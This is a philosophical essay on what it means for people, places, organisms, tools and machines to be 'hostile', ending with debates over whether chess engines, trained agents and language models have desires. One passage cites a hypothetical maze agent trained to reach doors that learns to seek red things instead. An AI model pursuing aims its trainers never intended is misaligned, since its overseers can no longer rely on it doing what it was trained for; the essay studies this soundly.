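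Hobbes thought people were at war for as long as they were known to be ready to fight and had no assurance of peace, even if no fighting took place. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Kings are at war in this sense when they keep guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Such a war can exist without hatred, but it requires parties that want things, form expectations about each other and are disposed to act on them.

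The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in 1932 that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. He insisted that people need not personally hate a political enemy, and may even do profitable business with one. In Latin, a private enemy is an *inimicus* and a public enemy is a *hostis*, the source of the word "hostile". Schmitt pointed out that the Latin Bible's command to love one's enemies uses the word for private enemies. He accepted that people easily come to see a public enemy as evil and ugly, but he did not think this was what made someone an enemy.

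On Schmitt's view, a group has an enemy when it judges that another group threatens its way of life and that it may have to fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that he allowed no outsider to overrule this judgement, much as nobody else can decide for a person under attack whether to fight back. The entry objects that a political community can cease to exist while all its members go on living. Naming an enemy therefore helps to define the group, and is never just a reaction to a threat to something that already exists. Schmitt's theory also calls for the elimination of internal enemies, which further weakens the comparison with self-defence. These are good objections to his view of when enmity is justified, but they do not affect his narrower claim that people can be enemies without personal hatred.

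In law, a conflict of interests can be enough to make someone hostile. Merriam-Webster quotes a legal text on a person whom a court brings into a lawsuit against his will. If his interests make him hostile to the original plaintiff, he must remain a defendant. He would still be hostile in this sense even if he were fond of the plaintiff.

### Winning and wanting someone to lose

Opposition is strictest in a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to zero. If a win at chess is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, one player can gain only what the other loses. Hobbes's enemies are not in a zero-sum game, because both would do better with peace.

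A chess engine searches for moves that lead to the highest payoff for its own side. Because its opponent's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed, these moves also lead to the lowest payoff for the opponent. An engine built to minimize its opponent's payoff, with the same search and the same way of scoring positions, would therefore play the same moves, and nobody could tell from its games which goal it was built for. The opposition comes from the rules of chess and would be just as strict if both players were machines.

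Winning at chess is no evidence that a program has a spiteful preference, because chess is zero-sum. To tell a spiteful program from one that maximizes only its own payoff, someone would have to test it in a game that is not zero-sum. Suppose sharing gives each player 3, while sabotage gives the program 2 and the other player −5. A program that maximizes only its own payoff will share. A spiteful program might instead maximize its own payoff minus k times the other player's. Sharing would then score 3 − 3k and sabotage 2 + 5k, so the program would choose sabotage whenever k was greater than 1/8.

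The opposition is also confined to the game, so the engine is hostile to a player's side without being hostile to the player. A woman who is trying to improve may want an engine that beats her, because she learns from her losses what she is doing wrong. Her payoff in the game is strictly opposed to the engine's, but a strong engine serves her interests better than a weak one.

### Hostile places

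A setting can be hostile even if nobody in it is. Merriam-Webster gives "not hospitable" as one meaning of "hostile", with the example of plants growing in a hostile environment. It also quotes a magazine article that calls space hostile because of its deadly vacuum, radiation and near absence of gravity. A setting is hostile only if it tends to damage the needs or interests of something. The setting doesn't need mental states, and neither does the thing it damages, as the plant example shows.

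Whether a setting is hostile depends on what is living in it or using it. A salt marsh kills most garden plants but suits the species that grow there, so anyone who calls it hostile needs to specify what it is hostile to.

Hostile architecture is the practice of designing places to discourage certain uses, for example by dividing a bench with armrests so that nobody can lie on it. The armrests keep a homeless man from lying down to sleep, while a commuter may find the bench comfortable, and the bench has no attitude towards either of them. The people who ordered it did have a purpose, but whether a device can be hostile because its makers were is a separate question. Suppose they had added the armrests only to help elderly people stand up. The homeless man would find the bench just as hard to sleep on, so as a setting it would be equally hostile to him.

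A hostile workplace is a less clear case, because it is largely people's behavior that makes it hostile. But those people may not have a hostile attitude. Men who tell demeaning jokes to amuse each other may have nothing against the woman at the next desk who has to listen to them all day.

### Spite without minds

Evolutionary biologists define spite without reference to minds. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) calls behaviour spiteful when it reduces the lifetime fitness of both the organism that performs it and the organism it harms. Fitness in the paper's model is the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Spite is difficult to explain because natural selection usually eliminates traits that leave an organism with fewer offspring.

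The biologist W. D. Hamilton found a condition under which it can evolve. A social trait spreads when

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the effect on the recipient and r is a measure of how closely related they are. The rule is best known as an explanation of altruism, in which an organism pays a cost to benefit its relatives and both r and b are positive. In spite, b is negative because the recipient loses. The product rb can then be positive only if r is negative too.

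Suppose that a trait leaves the actor with one fewer offspring and its victim with five fewer, so that c = 1 and b = −5, and that r = −0.3. Then rb − c = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is more than zero, so the trait spreads. If r were only −0.1, rb − c would be −0.5 and selection would act against the trait.

Relatedness, r, can be negative because it compares the victim with other organisms, which in Patel and colleagues' model are the neighbours that the actor leaves unharmed. If Q₁ is the probability that the actor shares a gene with its victim, and Q₂ the probability that it shares the gene with an unharmed neighbour, then r = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂). For example, when Q₁ is 0.22 and Q₂ is 0.4, r is −0.18 / 0.6, or −0.3. The actor may well share genes with its victim, but fewer than it shares with the unharmed neighbours.

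In the model, the genetic gain comes from the benefit to neighbours. The model assumes competition for a fixed number of places in the next generation, so all the gains and losses add up to zero. If the actor loses 1 and the victim loses 5, the neighbours gain 6 in total. Weighting each change by the probability of sharing the actor's gene gives −1 − (5 × 0.22) + (6 × 0.4) = 0.3. This is the earlier result of 0.5 multiplied by 1 − Q₂, so the two calculations always give the same answer about whether the trait will spread.

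The standard example is bacteria that release bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance* explains that in many species, cells burst and die when they release the toxin. Genetically identical cells nearby are immune, usually because they make a protective protein, and they benefit when their competitors die. Only a small fraction of the cells produce the toxin at any one time, so the strain survives.

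The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* sets out a prediction that follows from Hamilton's condition, which is that bacteria should produce the most toxin in infections where the strains are related to an intermediate degree. If a bacterium has too few close relatives nearby, hardly any will benefit from its toxin, and if nearly all its neighbours are close relatives, there are hardly any competitors to kill. Infections in which bacteria kill each other should also do less harm to the host. Two groups of experimenters found that fewer hosts died when infected with mixed strains of toxin-producing bacteria than with a single strain. This fits the theory, though comparing mixed and single strains cannot by itself show a peak at intermediate relatedness.

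Bacteria that kill themselves to poison others do not want anyone to suffer. An agent with a spiteful preference gives another's welfare negative weight, but the negative number in Hamilton's rule describes shared genes, not something a bacterium values. The trait also spreads only because the harm helps the bacterium's relatives. *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* points out that, for the producer's clone-mates, releasing the toxin is cooperation.

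### Whether the mindless senses are metaphors

Someone might object that only attitudes and intentional acts are literally hostile, and that calling a climate hostile or a bacterium spiteful is only a metaphor from human quarrels. Dictionary.com's entry *hostile* gives some support to this objection, since its usage note applies the word to the spirit, attitude or action of an enemy. But the entry also lists "not hospitable" as a meaning.

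A word can start as a metaphor and acquire a literal sense, so these words can be literal now even if the objection is right about their history. The mouth of a river presumably got its name from the mouths of animals, but a map can still be wrong about where it is. Similarly, a gardener who says that a salt marsh is hostile to roses is right if the conditions there kill roses and wrong if roses thrive. A claim that a game is zero-sum is true or false depending on the game's payoffs.

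Biologists can also be wrong about spite. Some had suggested that animals hold larger territories than they need in order to keep others out, even though they lose more than they gain. Patel and colleagues reanalysed a model of this behaviour and found that the behaviour was selfish. Taking extra land reduces the number of offspring an animal can produce, but those offspring face less competition, so the animal does not lose overall. Earlier researchers had counted this benefit separately from the animal's loss of offspring, which made the behaviour look spiteful.

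However, both ways of counting predict the same size of territory. The prediction depends on the costs, the benefits and the size of the population, and would be just as good without the word "spite". Predictive success is a good reason to think that the mindless senses describe something real, but it does not show that they describe the same thing as a hostile attitude.

Moving from one sense of "hostile" to another without noticing is a mistake. If someone has a hostile attitude, it may help to reassure them or clear up a misunderstanding, but neither would make a salt marsh less hostile. A lane where the taxi drives may be as hostile to pedestrians as a cliff path in fog, whatever is going on in the taxi's software, but it does not follow that the taxi has a hostile attitude toward them.

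## What it means to call a tool hostile

People get angry at a stone that hurts them even though they know it has no attitude towards them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a child who beats the stone, a dog that barks at it and a bad-tempered man who curses it. A moment's reflection usually corrects the feeling, because it makes no sense to take revenge on something that cannot feel. Reflection is less effective when the harm is serious. Smith thought that people would take pleasure in destroying an object that had accidentally killed a friend, and would often feel guilty of a sort of inhumanity if they did not.

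According to Smith, a fully proper object of resentment must have caused pain, be able to feel pain, and have acted from a design that we disapprove of. A stone meets only the first condition. A dog that bites can also feel pain, so Smith considered animals less improper objects of resentment than stones. He based the conditions on a resentful person's wish for the offender to suffer, know why, and be sorry, none of which a hammer can do. Like Hume's remark about hatred, these conditions concern whom it is proper to resent, and they leave open what the hammer's own attitude might be. A landmine is harder to classify than a stone because it causes pain by design, although the design is someone else's.

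### Guilty objects and hostile toast

In *Early Forms of Liability* (1881), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that ancient legal procedures against objects began as vengeance on the objects themselves, and that lawyers only later found more sensible reasons for them. He compared the procedures to the way even a civilised man kicks a door that has pinched his finger. The Athenians, for example, banished stones and pieces of steel that had killed someone. Under the laws of King Alfred, if a tree killed a man at work, his relatives received the tree and had thirty nights to take it off the land.

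In medieval England, an animal or object that caused a death was a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown, which was supposed to spend the money on pious causes. Holmes quotes a book from about 1530 which explains that if a man kills someone with another man's sword, the sword is forfeit even though its owner has done nothing wrong. This looks like a belief that objects can be guilty.

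Butler (2020) explains in *Carts, Ships, and Trains* that the one clear rule for forfeiting an object was that it had to be moving when it caused the death, and that juries used this rule to protect their neighbours. When a mill killed a man in 1377, the jurors declared only the moving part forfeit, valuing it at three shillings, and the miller kept his mill. In 1386, a ten-year-old boy had a seizure on board a ship, fell and smashed his head on some rocks. The jurors blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence.

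A servant drowned while carrying £50 of his master's money in the lining of his shirt, and the bishop of Ely's men declared that the money had caused his death, which allowed the bishop to claim it as a deodand. Butler thinks the declaration was plainly false. The master recovered the money by petitioning the king, who compensated the bishop. In such cases people seem to have chosen the guilty object with its value in mind. The practice also had a religious purpose that did not require a guilty object. A definition quoted in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* says that the money went to the poor to appease God's wrath. The deodand is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought carts and mills bore ill will. Parliament abolished it in 1846, largely because railway companies were tired of losing trains to juries that wanted to hold them accountable for deaths.

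A century later the humorist Paul Jennings made a joke of the same idea. His *Report on Resistentialism*, published in the Spectator in 1948, introduced a fictional school of Paris philosophers whose slogan was "Les choses sont contre nous" ("Things are against us"). In a longer version, a Cambridge psychologist drops toast and marmalade on four hundred pieces of carpet, from coarse matting to Chinese silk. The better the carpet, the more often the toast lands marmalade down. On the cheapest carpet it always lands marmalade up, unless the psychologist hides the better carpets so that the toast doesn't know about them.

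Jennings also invented a German forerunner who wrote of the hatred of Things, and complained that one could never be sure whether Things hated us or we hated them. A follow-up letter, The Spectator's *Resistentialism* (1948), reports a split in the movement between pessimists, who dwell on the Thing that is "utterly indifferent to man", and optimists, who prefer the Thing that has some relation to man, even a hostile one. There may be some psychological truth in this, since someone whose printer has just failed may find it easier to believe that the printer is against him than that it is indifferent to him.

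### Why people see minds in objects

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the experimenters shifted slightly between exposures. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel asked 34 women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The others all saw the shapes as living beings, usually people but birds in two cases.

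Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked them what kind of person the large triangle was. All but one used at least one word from a group that included "aggressive", "mean" and "bully". This shows that the women agreed about the triangle's personality, but not how readily people see hostility unprompted, because the women had been told to look for a personality. Heider and Simmel attributed the agreement to the way the shapes moved. The large triangle hits the small one more often than the small one hits back, and drives it against a wall.

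They then showed the film backwards to 44 more women. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whose executioner had come for him, and in another it was a father who hardly fought back when his wife attacked him. Both showings used the same cardboard shapes, so the difference between a bully and a victim came from the order of the movements and from the viewers.

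Experiments on gadgets suggest another reason why people see minds in things. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) argues that people do this partly because they want to understand, predict and control what is around them, and human motives are the explanation they know best. If so, an object should seem to have more of a mind when it behaves unpredictably. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives the example of a car that won't start. The driver attributes a mind to it and gets angry at it, but would have thought no more about it if it had started.

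Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two answers had a correlation of 0.52. In a separate group of 63 students, the correlation between how often computers malfunctioned and how much they seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. These correlations can't show that malfunctions made the students see minds in their computers. Someone who knows little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be quicker to talk about them as if they were people.

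To test the cause, the researchers gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets and varied only whether each gadget was predictable. For example, some participants read that the owner of Clocky, a furry alarm clock, could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, with no mention of control. Participants then rated how much each gadget had traits such as intentions, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was statistically reliable, but both averages were near the bottom of the scale.

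To test whether people were only speaking metaphorically, Waytz and colleagues repeated the procedure with 23 people in a brain scanner. When these people judged the unpredictable gadgets, a part of the prefrontal cortex that is also involved in thinking about other people's minds was more active. The researchers took this to suggest that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a metaphor. The same region is involved in other things, including processing rewards, but its activity rose and fell with that of other areas associated with thinking about minds, which makes their interpretation more plausible.

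In another study, 55 museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot on a screen, which gave random answers. Visitors saw more of a mind in the robot when it gave five of each answer than when it gave the same answer eight times out of ten, although the difference was clear only compared with a robot that mostly said no. In a final study, people who had thought of something in human terms found it more predictable and easier to understand.

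None of these ratings measured hostility specifically. But Waytz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to blame an intentional agent for bad or unexpected events. A printer jam just before a deadline is both bad and unexpected.

These experiments are about the people who see a mind in an object, and the results would have been the same whether or not the object had one. People saw more of a mind in Clocky under one description than under another, though the clock was the same. The brain scans recorded activity in people's brains and could not have revealed anything about an alarm clock. Heider and Simmel said explicitly that they were not testing whether their viewers' responses were correct. The experiments also do not prove that every such attribution is false, since people use the same habits to understand one another and are often right. To find out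 whether a particular object has a mind, people have to study the object.

### Nonsense, falsehood or pretence

Suppose a man hits his thumb and says, "This hammer hates me." A philosopher might object that the man has made a category mistake, like calling a prime number jealous, and that what he said is neither true nor false. The objection has some force, since it would be absurd to praise a hammer for its tolerance.

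However, a short argument seems to show that the remark is false. Nothing can hate a man without having some view of him, and the hammer has no view of anyone, so it doesn't hate him. An old Scottish law book that Holmes quotes makes much the same argument about a man who falls into a mill dam and dies under the wheel. According to the book, the mill is not guilty, because a dead thing can commit no felony, and so the lord does not forfeit it.

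Someone who thinks the remark is a category mistake can reply that "the hammer doesn't hate him" only means that the question of hatred does not arise. This disagreement matters little for a hammer, since both sides agree that no hammer hates anyone. It would matter much more for a machine that had learned its behaviour and that nobody fully understood. Anyone who called the question meaningless before finding out how the machine worked would be assuming that it was like a hammer in this respect.

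The simplest alternative is that the man's remark makes sense but is false. The hammer has no target, evaluates nothing, desires nothing and feels nothing, so it has no attitude that could persist. Jennings's story about toast supports this view, because readers know what toast would have to do to be against them. It would have to respond to the price of the carpet and to what it had learned about other carpets. Readers can understand the story even though real toast does neither.

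But the man with the sore thumb knows that his hammer doesn't hate him, so he isn't mistaken, nor is he lying, because he doesn't expect anyone to believe him. Explaining to him that hammers have no attitudes would miss the point. The low ratings for Clocky and the other gadgets also suggest that few adults hold such beliefs when asked to be literal.

Someone who calls a hammer hostile may be pretending that it is a person with a grudge, and so convey something true, such as that this is the third mishap today. Claims made within the pretence can still be right or wrong. If one office printer jams before every deadline and another never fails, a new employee would be wrong to say that the employees are hated by the second printer rather than the first. In Holmes's legal example, saying that a ship "has to pay" for a collision is a dramatic way of saying that a court will sell one person's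 property to pay for a wrong that someone else did.

People who call a tool hostile may be pretending, but they can forget this or reason as though they had forgotten. Holmes quotes a judgment by US Chief Justice John Marshall about a ship that was used to commit an offence against its owner's wishes. Marshall accepted that inanimate matter can commit no offence, but he argued that the crew animated this ship and that it acted and spoke through its master, so it was reasonable for the owner to lose it. There may have been good practical reasons for seizing ships, especially when the owners lived abroad, but Holmes complained that great lawyers had been satisfied by a figure of speech. Some people may also not be pretending at all, such as a small child who beats a stone.

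The best view is that "this hammer hates me" is false and that adults who say it are usually pretending. These claims are compatible because the first is about what the words mean and the second is about what people are doing with them. A tool can still be hostile in the sense that a salt marsh is hostile to roses. Scissors that blister the hands of left-handed people are hostile to them in this sense.

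### Landmines and traps

Somebody meant a landmine to do harm, unlike a hammer that slips. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams points out that anger at a machine can be anger at the people behind it. Williams is angered by a supermarket checkout that keeps locking and calling an attendant to check for theft. The checkout reflects the company's interest in preventing losses, so the anger is at least partly a response to people. Williams also thinks that machines such as chatbots can express ill will when none exists.

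A threatening letter expresses ill will, although paper and ink have no attitudes. People sincerely call the letter hostile because of what the writer meant by it. A landmine can be hostile in the same way, since its purpose of causing harm derives from the soldiers who buried it to kill or maim whoever came along the path.

A landmine gets only its purpose from the soldiers who bury it. They may hate the enemy, think him wicked and want him dead for its own sake, but the mine has a plate that moves under enough weight, and nothing in it corresponds to their opinion of the enemy or to their wanting anything. Nothing in it even specifies whom they meant to kill, so it will also explode under a child or a cow. If the soldiers hated nobody and only wanted to hold a road, they would bury the same mine, and it would be just as dangerous.

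A mousetrap is designed for a particular victim, but that doesn't make the trap itself hostile. The bait is something mice like and the spring is strong enough to kill one, so a stranger could work out what the trap was for. Yet the trap is about mice only in the way that a thermometer's reading is about the temperature of a room. The maker used knowledge of what mice like to deceive them, so any treachery is the maker's. The maker need not hate mice either, and may only want to keep them out of the flour.

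Suppose a farmer steps on a mine long after the war has ended, when the soldiers who laid it and the officers who gave the orders have all died. The mine still has its purpose, because the soldiers gave it that purpose when they buried it, just as a threatening letter is still a threatening letter after its writer has died. But nobody is hostile to the farmer, and perhaps nobody ever was. The soldiers wanted to stop an army that no longer exists, and some of them might have been horrified to learn whom they had killed. The field was hostile to the farmer in the sense that a place can be, but it would have been just as hostile if the explosive had got there without anyone's help.

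The person who lays a mine can have a different purpose from the manufacturer who made it. A soldier preparing a training ground might confuse two crates and bury live mines instead of harmless practice ones. The manufacturer made those mines to kill and maim, but nobody put them there to hurt the recruits who will cross the ground. If an enemy deliberately buried an identical mine a few metres away, it would be just as dangerous to the recruits. But only the enemy's mine would be there to harm them, because someone buried it for that purpose.

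By the same reasoning, the bench with armrests isn't hostile in the way a threatening letter is unless the people who ordered the armrests wanted to keep homeless people from lying down.

A kitchen knife is made for cutting vegetables and has no harmful purpose until a murderer picks it up. He gives it that purpose briefly, without changing the knife, and unlike a mine, it can't carry out the purpose once he puts it down. Afterwards the family may be unable to bear having the knife in the house, and Smith would have understood if they wanted to destroy it. For centuries, an English indictment for such a killing had to state the weapon's value so that the Crown could claim it. But if someone washed the knife and put it back in the drawer, a cook who knew nothing about the murder could chop onions with it without being mistaken about the knife.

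## When a machine has aims of its own

Unlike a mine or a knife, a heat-seeking missile can follow its target. It turns when the aircraft turns, and if it swings too far to the left, it corrects to the right. Someone watching might say that it was trying to hit the aircraft, which is harder to dismiss than the claim that a hammer was trying to hit a thumb. It also matters more, because hating requires wanting, and a machine that could try to do something might also be able to want something.

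### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) is the classic defence of such remarks. In it, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow argued that some machines are purposeful in their own right. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

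Rosenblueth and colleagues considered what affects an object from outside and what the object does, but not its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. Many machines don't meet this definition. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position, and a gun can be fired at random. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

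Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses negative feedback, which means it adjusts what it does according to the gap between its present state and its goal, so as to close that gap. If the torpedo is pointing ten degrees to the left of a ship, it steers right. At two degrees it steers right more gently, and at zero it holds its course. If the corrections are too strong, the torpedo overshoots, corrects too far the other way and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further until the water spills.

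An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as purposeful. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the paper defines behaviour so broadly that even a motionless object behaves if other things are moving around it. That object would still not be purposeful, because purposeful behaviour has to draw on the object's own energy. But a heating system with a thermostat does seem purposeful under this definition, since it responds to the difference between the room's temperature and the one set on the dial.

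John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He argued that if thermostats had them too, minds would be everywhere, and a theory of the mind could no longer explain what is special about having one.

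Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that they had defined purpose and made no claim about beliefs or desires. Their definition does identify a real difference between a torpedo and a gun, but it doesn't identify wanting. A man can spend years looking for treasure that nobody ever buried, so no signal from the treasure could be guiding him. To want it, he must represent something that may not exist, which a thermostat doesn't need to do. Feedback also doesn't settle whose goal a device is pursuing. A householder sets the thermostat and a pilot selects the target aircraft, so a device can steer itself and still be a tool.

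### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance sets a higher standard. A person taking this stance towards something works out what information it has and what its goals would be, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals given that information. Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance.

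The word "voluminously" excludes very simple devices. Someone who knows that a thermostat turns on the heating below 19°C can already predict everything it will do, so being told that it wants the room to be warm adds nothing. Attributing a goal to a heat-seeking missile helps only slightly more, because "it steers towards heat" already describes nearly everything it does. But a good chess player who assumes that a chess engine wants to win will often predict its moves correctly, even in positions that have never occurred before.

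People disagree about whether the engine therefore has wants. Keshet regards the intentional stance as a way of predicting behaviour, which cannot show that a system's states mean anything to the system itself. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes a position between Keshet's and Dennett's. He thinks that if the intentional stance explains a system's behaviour well, this is evidence that the system is an agent, but not what makes it one. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and List thinks people can believe in a machine's goals for the same reason.

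List's version is better than Dennett's because it allows for mistakes. Much of a puppet's behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance. It runs away if it sees a crocodile, and it hits the policeman if it has a stick. But the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain all this, and the puppet has none. So an explanation in terms of goals has to work, and the goals also have to belong to the thing whose behaviour they explain.

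### Whose purposes they are

Searle thinks that computer programs have no intrinsic (or "original") intentionality. In his view, any intentionality a computer seems to have is derived, like that of a thermometer's reading, and exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. He thinks people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

His argument, known as the Chinese room, is a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses an English rulebook, which identifies the symbols only by their shapes, to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. By following the rulebook, he has done everything a computer running the same program would do, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes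 that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to wanting. Suppose the symbols encode positions and moves in chess, and the rulebook is the program of a strong engine. Searle would beat people at chess without wanting to, or even knowing that he was playing. One reply is that he is only part of the system, and the whole system might want to win even if he doesn't. In the Chinese case, Searle answers this reply by imagining that he memorises the rulebook and works outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him. He would still understand no Chinese. His critics can reply that his head might then hold a second set of beliefs and desires, which Searle finds absurd. Altehenger and colleagues find arguments of this kind unconvincing, and the dispute remains open.

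Searle says that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that a manufactured machine could think too if it had the causal powers of a brain. He denies only that a program could supply those powers. List cites a passage in which Dennett describes a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion mindless cells. If such cells can make up a person who wants things, we can't conclude that a machine wants nothing just because its parts are mindless.

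A machine's aims could also come from its makers without being merely derived. Parents may bring up a child to love music, but the love is still the child's. As Altehenger and colleagues point out, people do not choose the desires they are born with either. One way to tell a derived purpose from an aim of the machine's own is to imagine that the makers had built exactly the same machine but meant something different by it. A derived purpose would change, as a mine's would if the soldier who buried it had meant something different. Suppose a programmer tries to write a chess engine that loses as fast as possible, but gets a plus sign wrong. The engine's derived purpose is to lose, but it searches for winning moves, and would do so whatever anyone had meant.

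Learned systems can pass this test even if no programmer makes a mistake. In the mazes that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, an agent trained to reach doors might end up seeking red things instead. Its trainers never wanted that, so the aim cannot come from their purposes. But this doesn't show that the agent desires red things. Rivers reach the sea without anyone having intended it, and they have no desire to get there. Ruling out the makers' purposes as the explanation still leaves open what a desire is.

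### Four theories of desire

Altehenger and colleagues apply four theories of desire to the profit-driven taxi to see whether it has intrinsic desires, which do not depend on more basic ones. A hater's desire for harm is intrinsic, unlike a desire for money to buy food. They argue that the taxi has intrinsic desires on three of the theories and might have them on the fourth. The results are more varied for the missile, the chess engine and a system trained by reinforcement, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward.

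The simplest theory is the standard functionalist one, that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A cat that wants to get into the kitchen will try the window if the door is shut. The missile has only one way of reaching its target, and will not wait behind a hill for the aircraft to come back. The chess engine is much more flexible, and will attack, retreat or sacrifice its queen, whichever it calculates will lead to a win. But it will never try to distract its opponent, because it represents nothing beyond the board. If it has a desire to win, that desire is very narrow. A system trained by reinforcement learning could resemble either machine. It may have learned a fixed reaction to each situation, or it may be able to find new routes to the same result.

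Someone could object that none of these machines has real beliefs, and so none has desires that depend on beliefs, because a state may count as a belief only if it also affects what its owner says. Altehenger and colleagues reply that by this standard infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, would have no desires either. They think any standard loose enough to include these will also include some machines. They add that such machines would have minds only in a minimal sense, without consciousness or emotions.

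On the teleofunctional theory, whether a state is a desire also depends on its history. A desire for something is a state whose function is to cause the actions the agent believes will bring that thing about. A state can have a function it fails to perform, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Evolution and learning can both give states functions. Altehenger and colleagues argue that design can too, since otherwise an android that worked inside exactly as a human does would have no desires. On this theory, a missile that chases a decoy flare has gone wrong because its designers built it to hit aircraft. But the signal from the missile's sensor moves the fins directly, so there is no separate state to combine with beliefs. The chess engine does have separate parts for representing positions and scoring them, and its designers gave the scoring part the function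 of guiding the engine towards wins.

This theory can leave it unclear what a trained system wants. The history of the agent in the mazes with red doors fits two functions equally well, reaching doors and reaching red things. Under the simpler functionalist theory, we would look at what the agent does once the doors are blue.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend a reward theory, which identifies desires with states of a learning system. In Altehenger and colleagues' example, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing that step and making his own. According to the reward theory, wanting people to smile at him is just having a learning system that responds to smiles in this way.

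On this theory, the missile has no desires because it doesn't learn. The same is true of a chess engine whose scoring rule never changes, however well it plays. A system that is still learning from reinforcement is a much stronger candidate for having desires. Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer game character that adjusts its behaviour to a human player's feedback, and they conclude that on this theory it has an intrinsic desire for positive feedback.

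This conclusion is hard to extend to trained systems in general, for two reasons. First, developers can switch off learning when training ends. A copy of a system with learning on and a copy with it off might behave identically for an hour, but on the reward theory only the first would have desires, which is hard to believe. Second, the theory requires the system itself to represent the outcome that triggers the learning signal. In many training set-ups, a separate program checks whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent's network may not represent success at all. The taxi avoids this problem only because Altehenger and colleagues stipulate that its own representation of maximized profit produces the learning signal.

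On the phenomenological theory, to want something is to be disposed to have certain feelings about it, such as pleasure on coming to believe that it has happened. Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether any machine wants things in this sense, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, and so nobody can rule out that some machines have them. We have no particular reason to think that a missile or a chess engine feels pleasure, and a trained system's skill at reaching its goals would not be good evidence that the system does. The unfeeling persecutor, who seems to want his victims gone, is as much a problem for this theory as for the view that hatred requires feeling.

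The functionalist theory is the most useful of the four for deciding whether a machine could hate, if "whatever actions" is taken seriously. A hater's desire is dangerous because the hater will look for another way to do harm when the first one fails. By that standard, the missile has no desires and the chess engine has at most a very limited one, while each trained system has to be examined individually.

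### The dispute about current systems

List thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as having beliefs and desires. His definitions are easy to satisfy. A belief is a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. He argues that a correct description of a system's low-level algorithm can leave out its goals, just as a description of someone's neurons can leave out why she voted as she did.

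Critics object that a language model only produces text that fits its input statistically. List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text may come to have beliefs because they help it predict, just as accurate beliefs about the route help a person get from Prague to Toronto. This is a good reply about beliefs, but a weaker one about desires. To predict a story about a woman travelling to Toronto, a model might need to represent where Toronto is and that she wants to get there, but it doesn't need to want to go anywhere itself.

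Keshet argues that language models don't choose anything. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a procedure then selects one. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. If the procedure samples from these probabilities, about four runs in ten will produce "no". Keshet is right that the model hasn't changed its mind in those runs, and that a random draw is not a choice. But developers can also have the procedure always take the most probable token. That removes the randomness, but it is still just as unclear whether the model wants anything.

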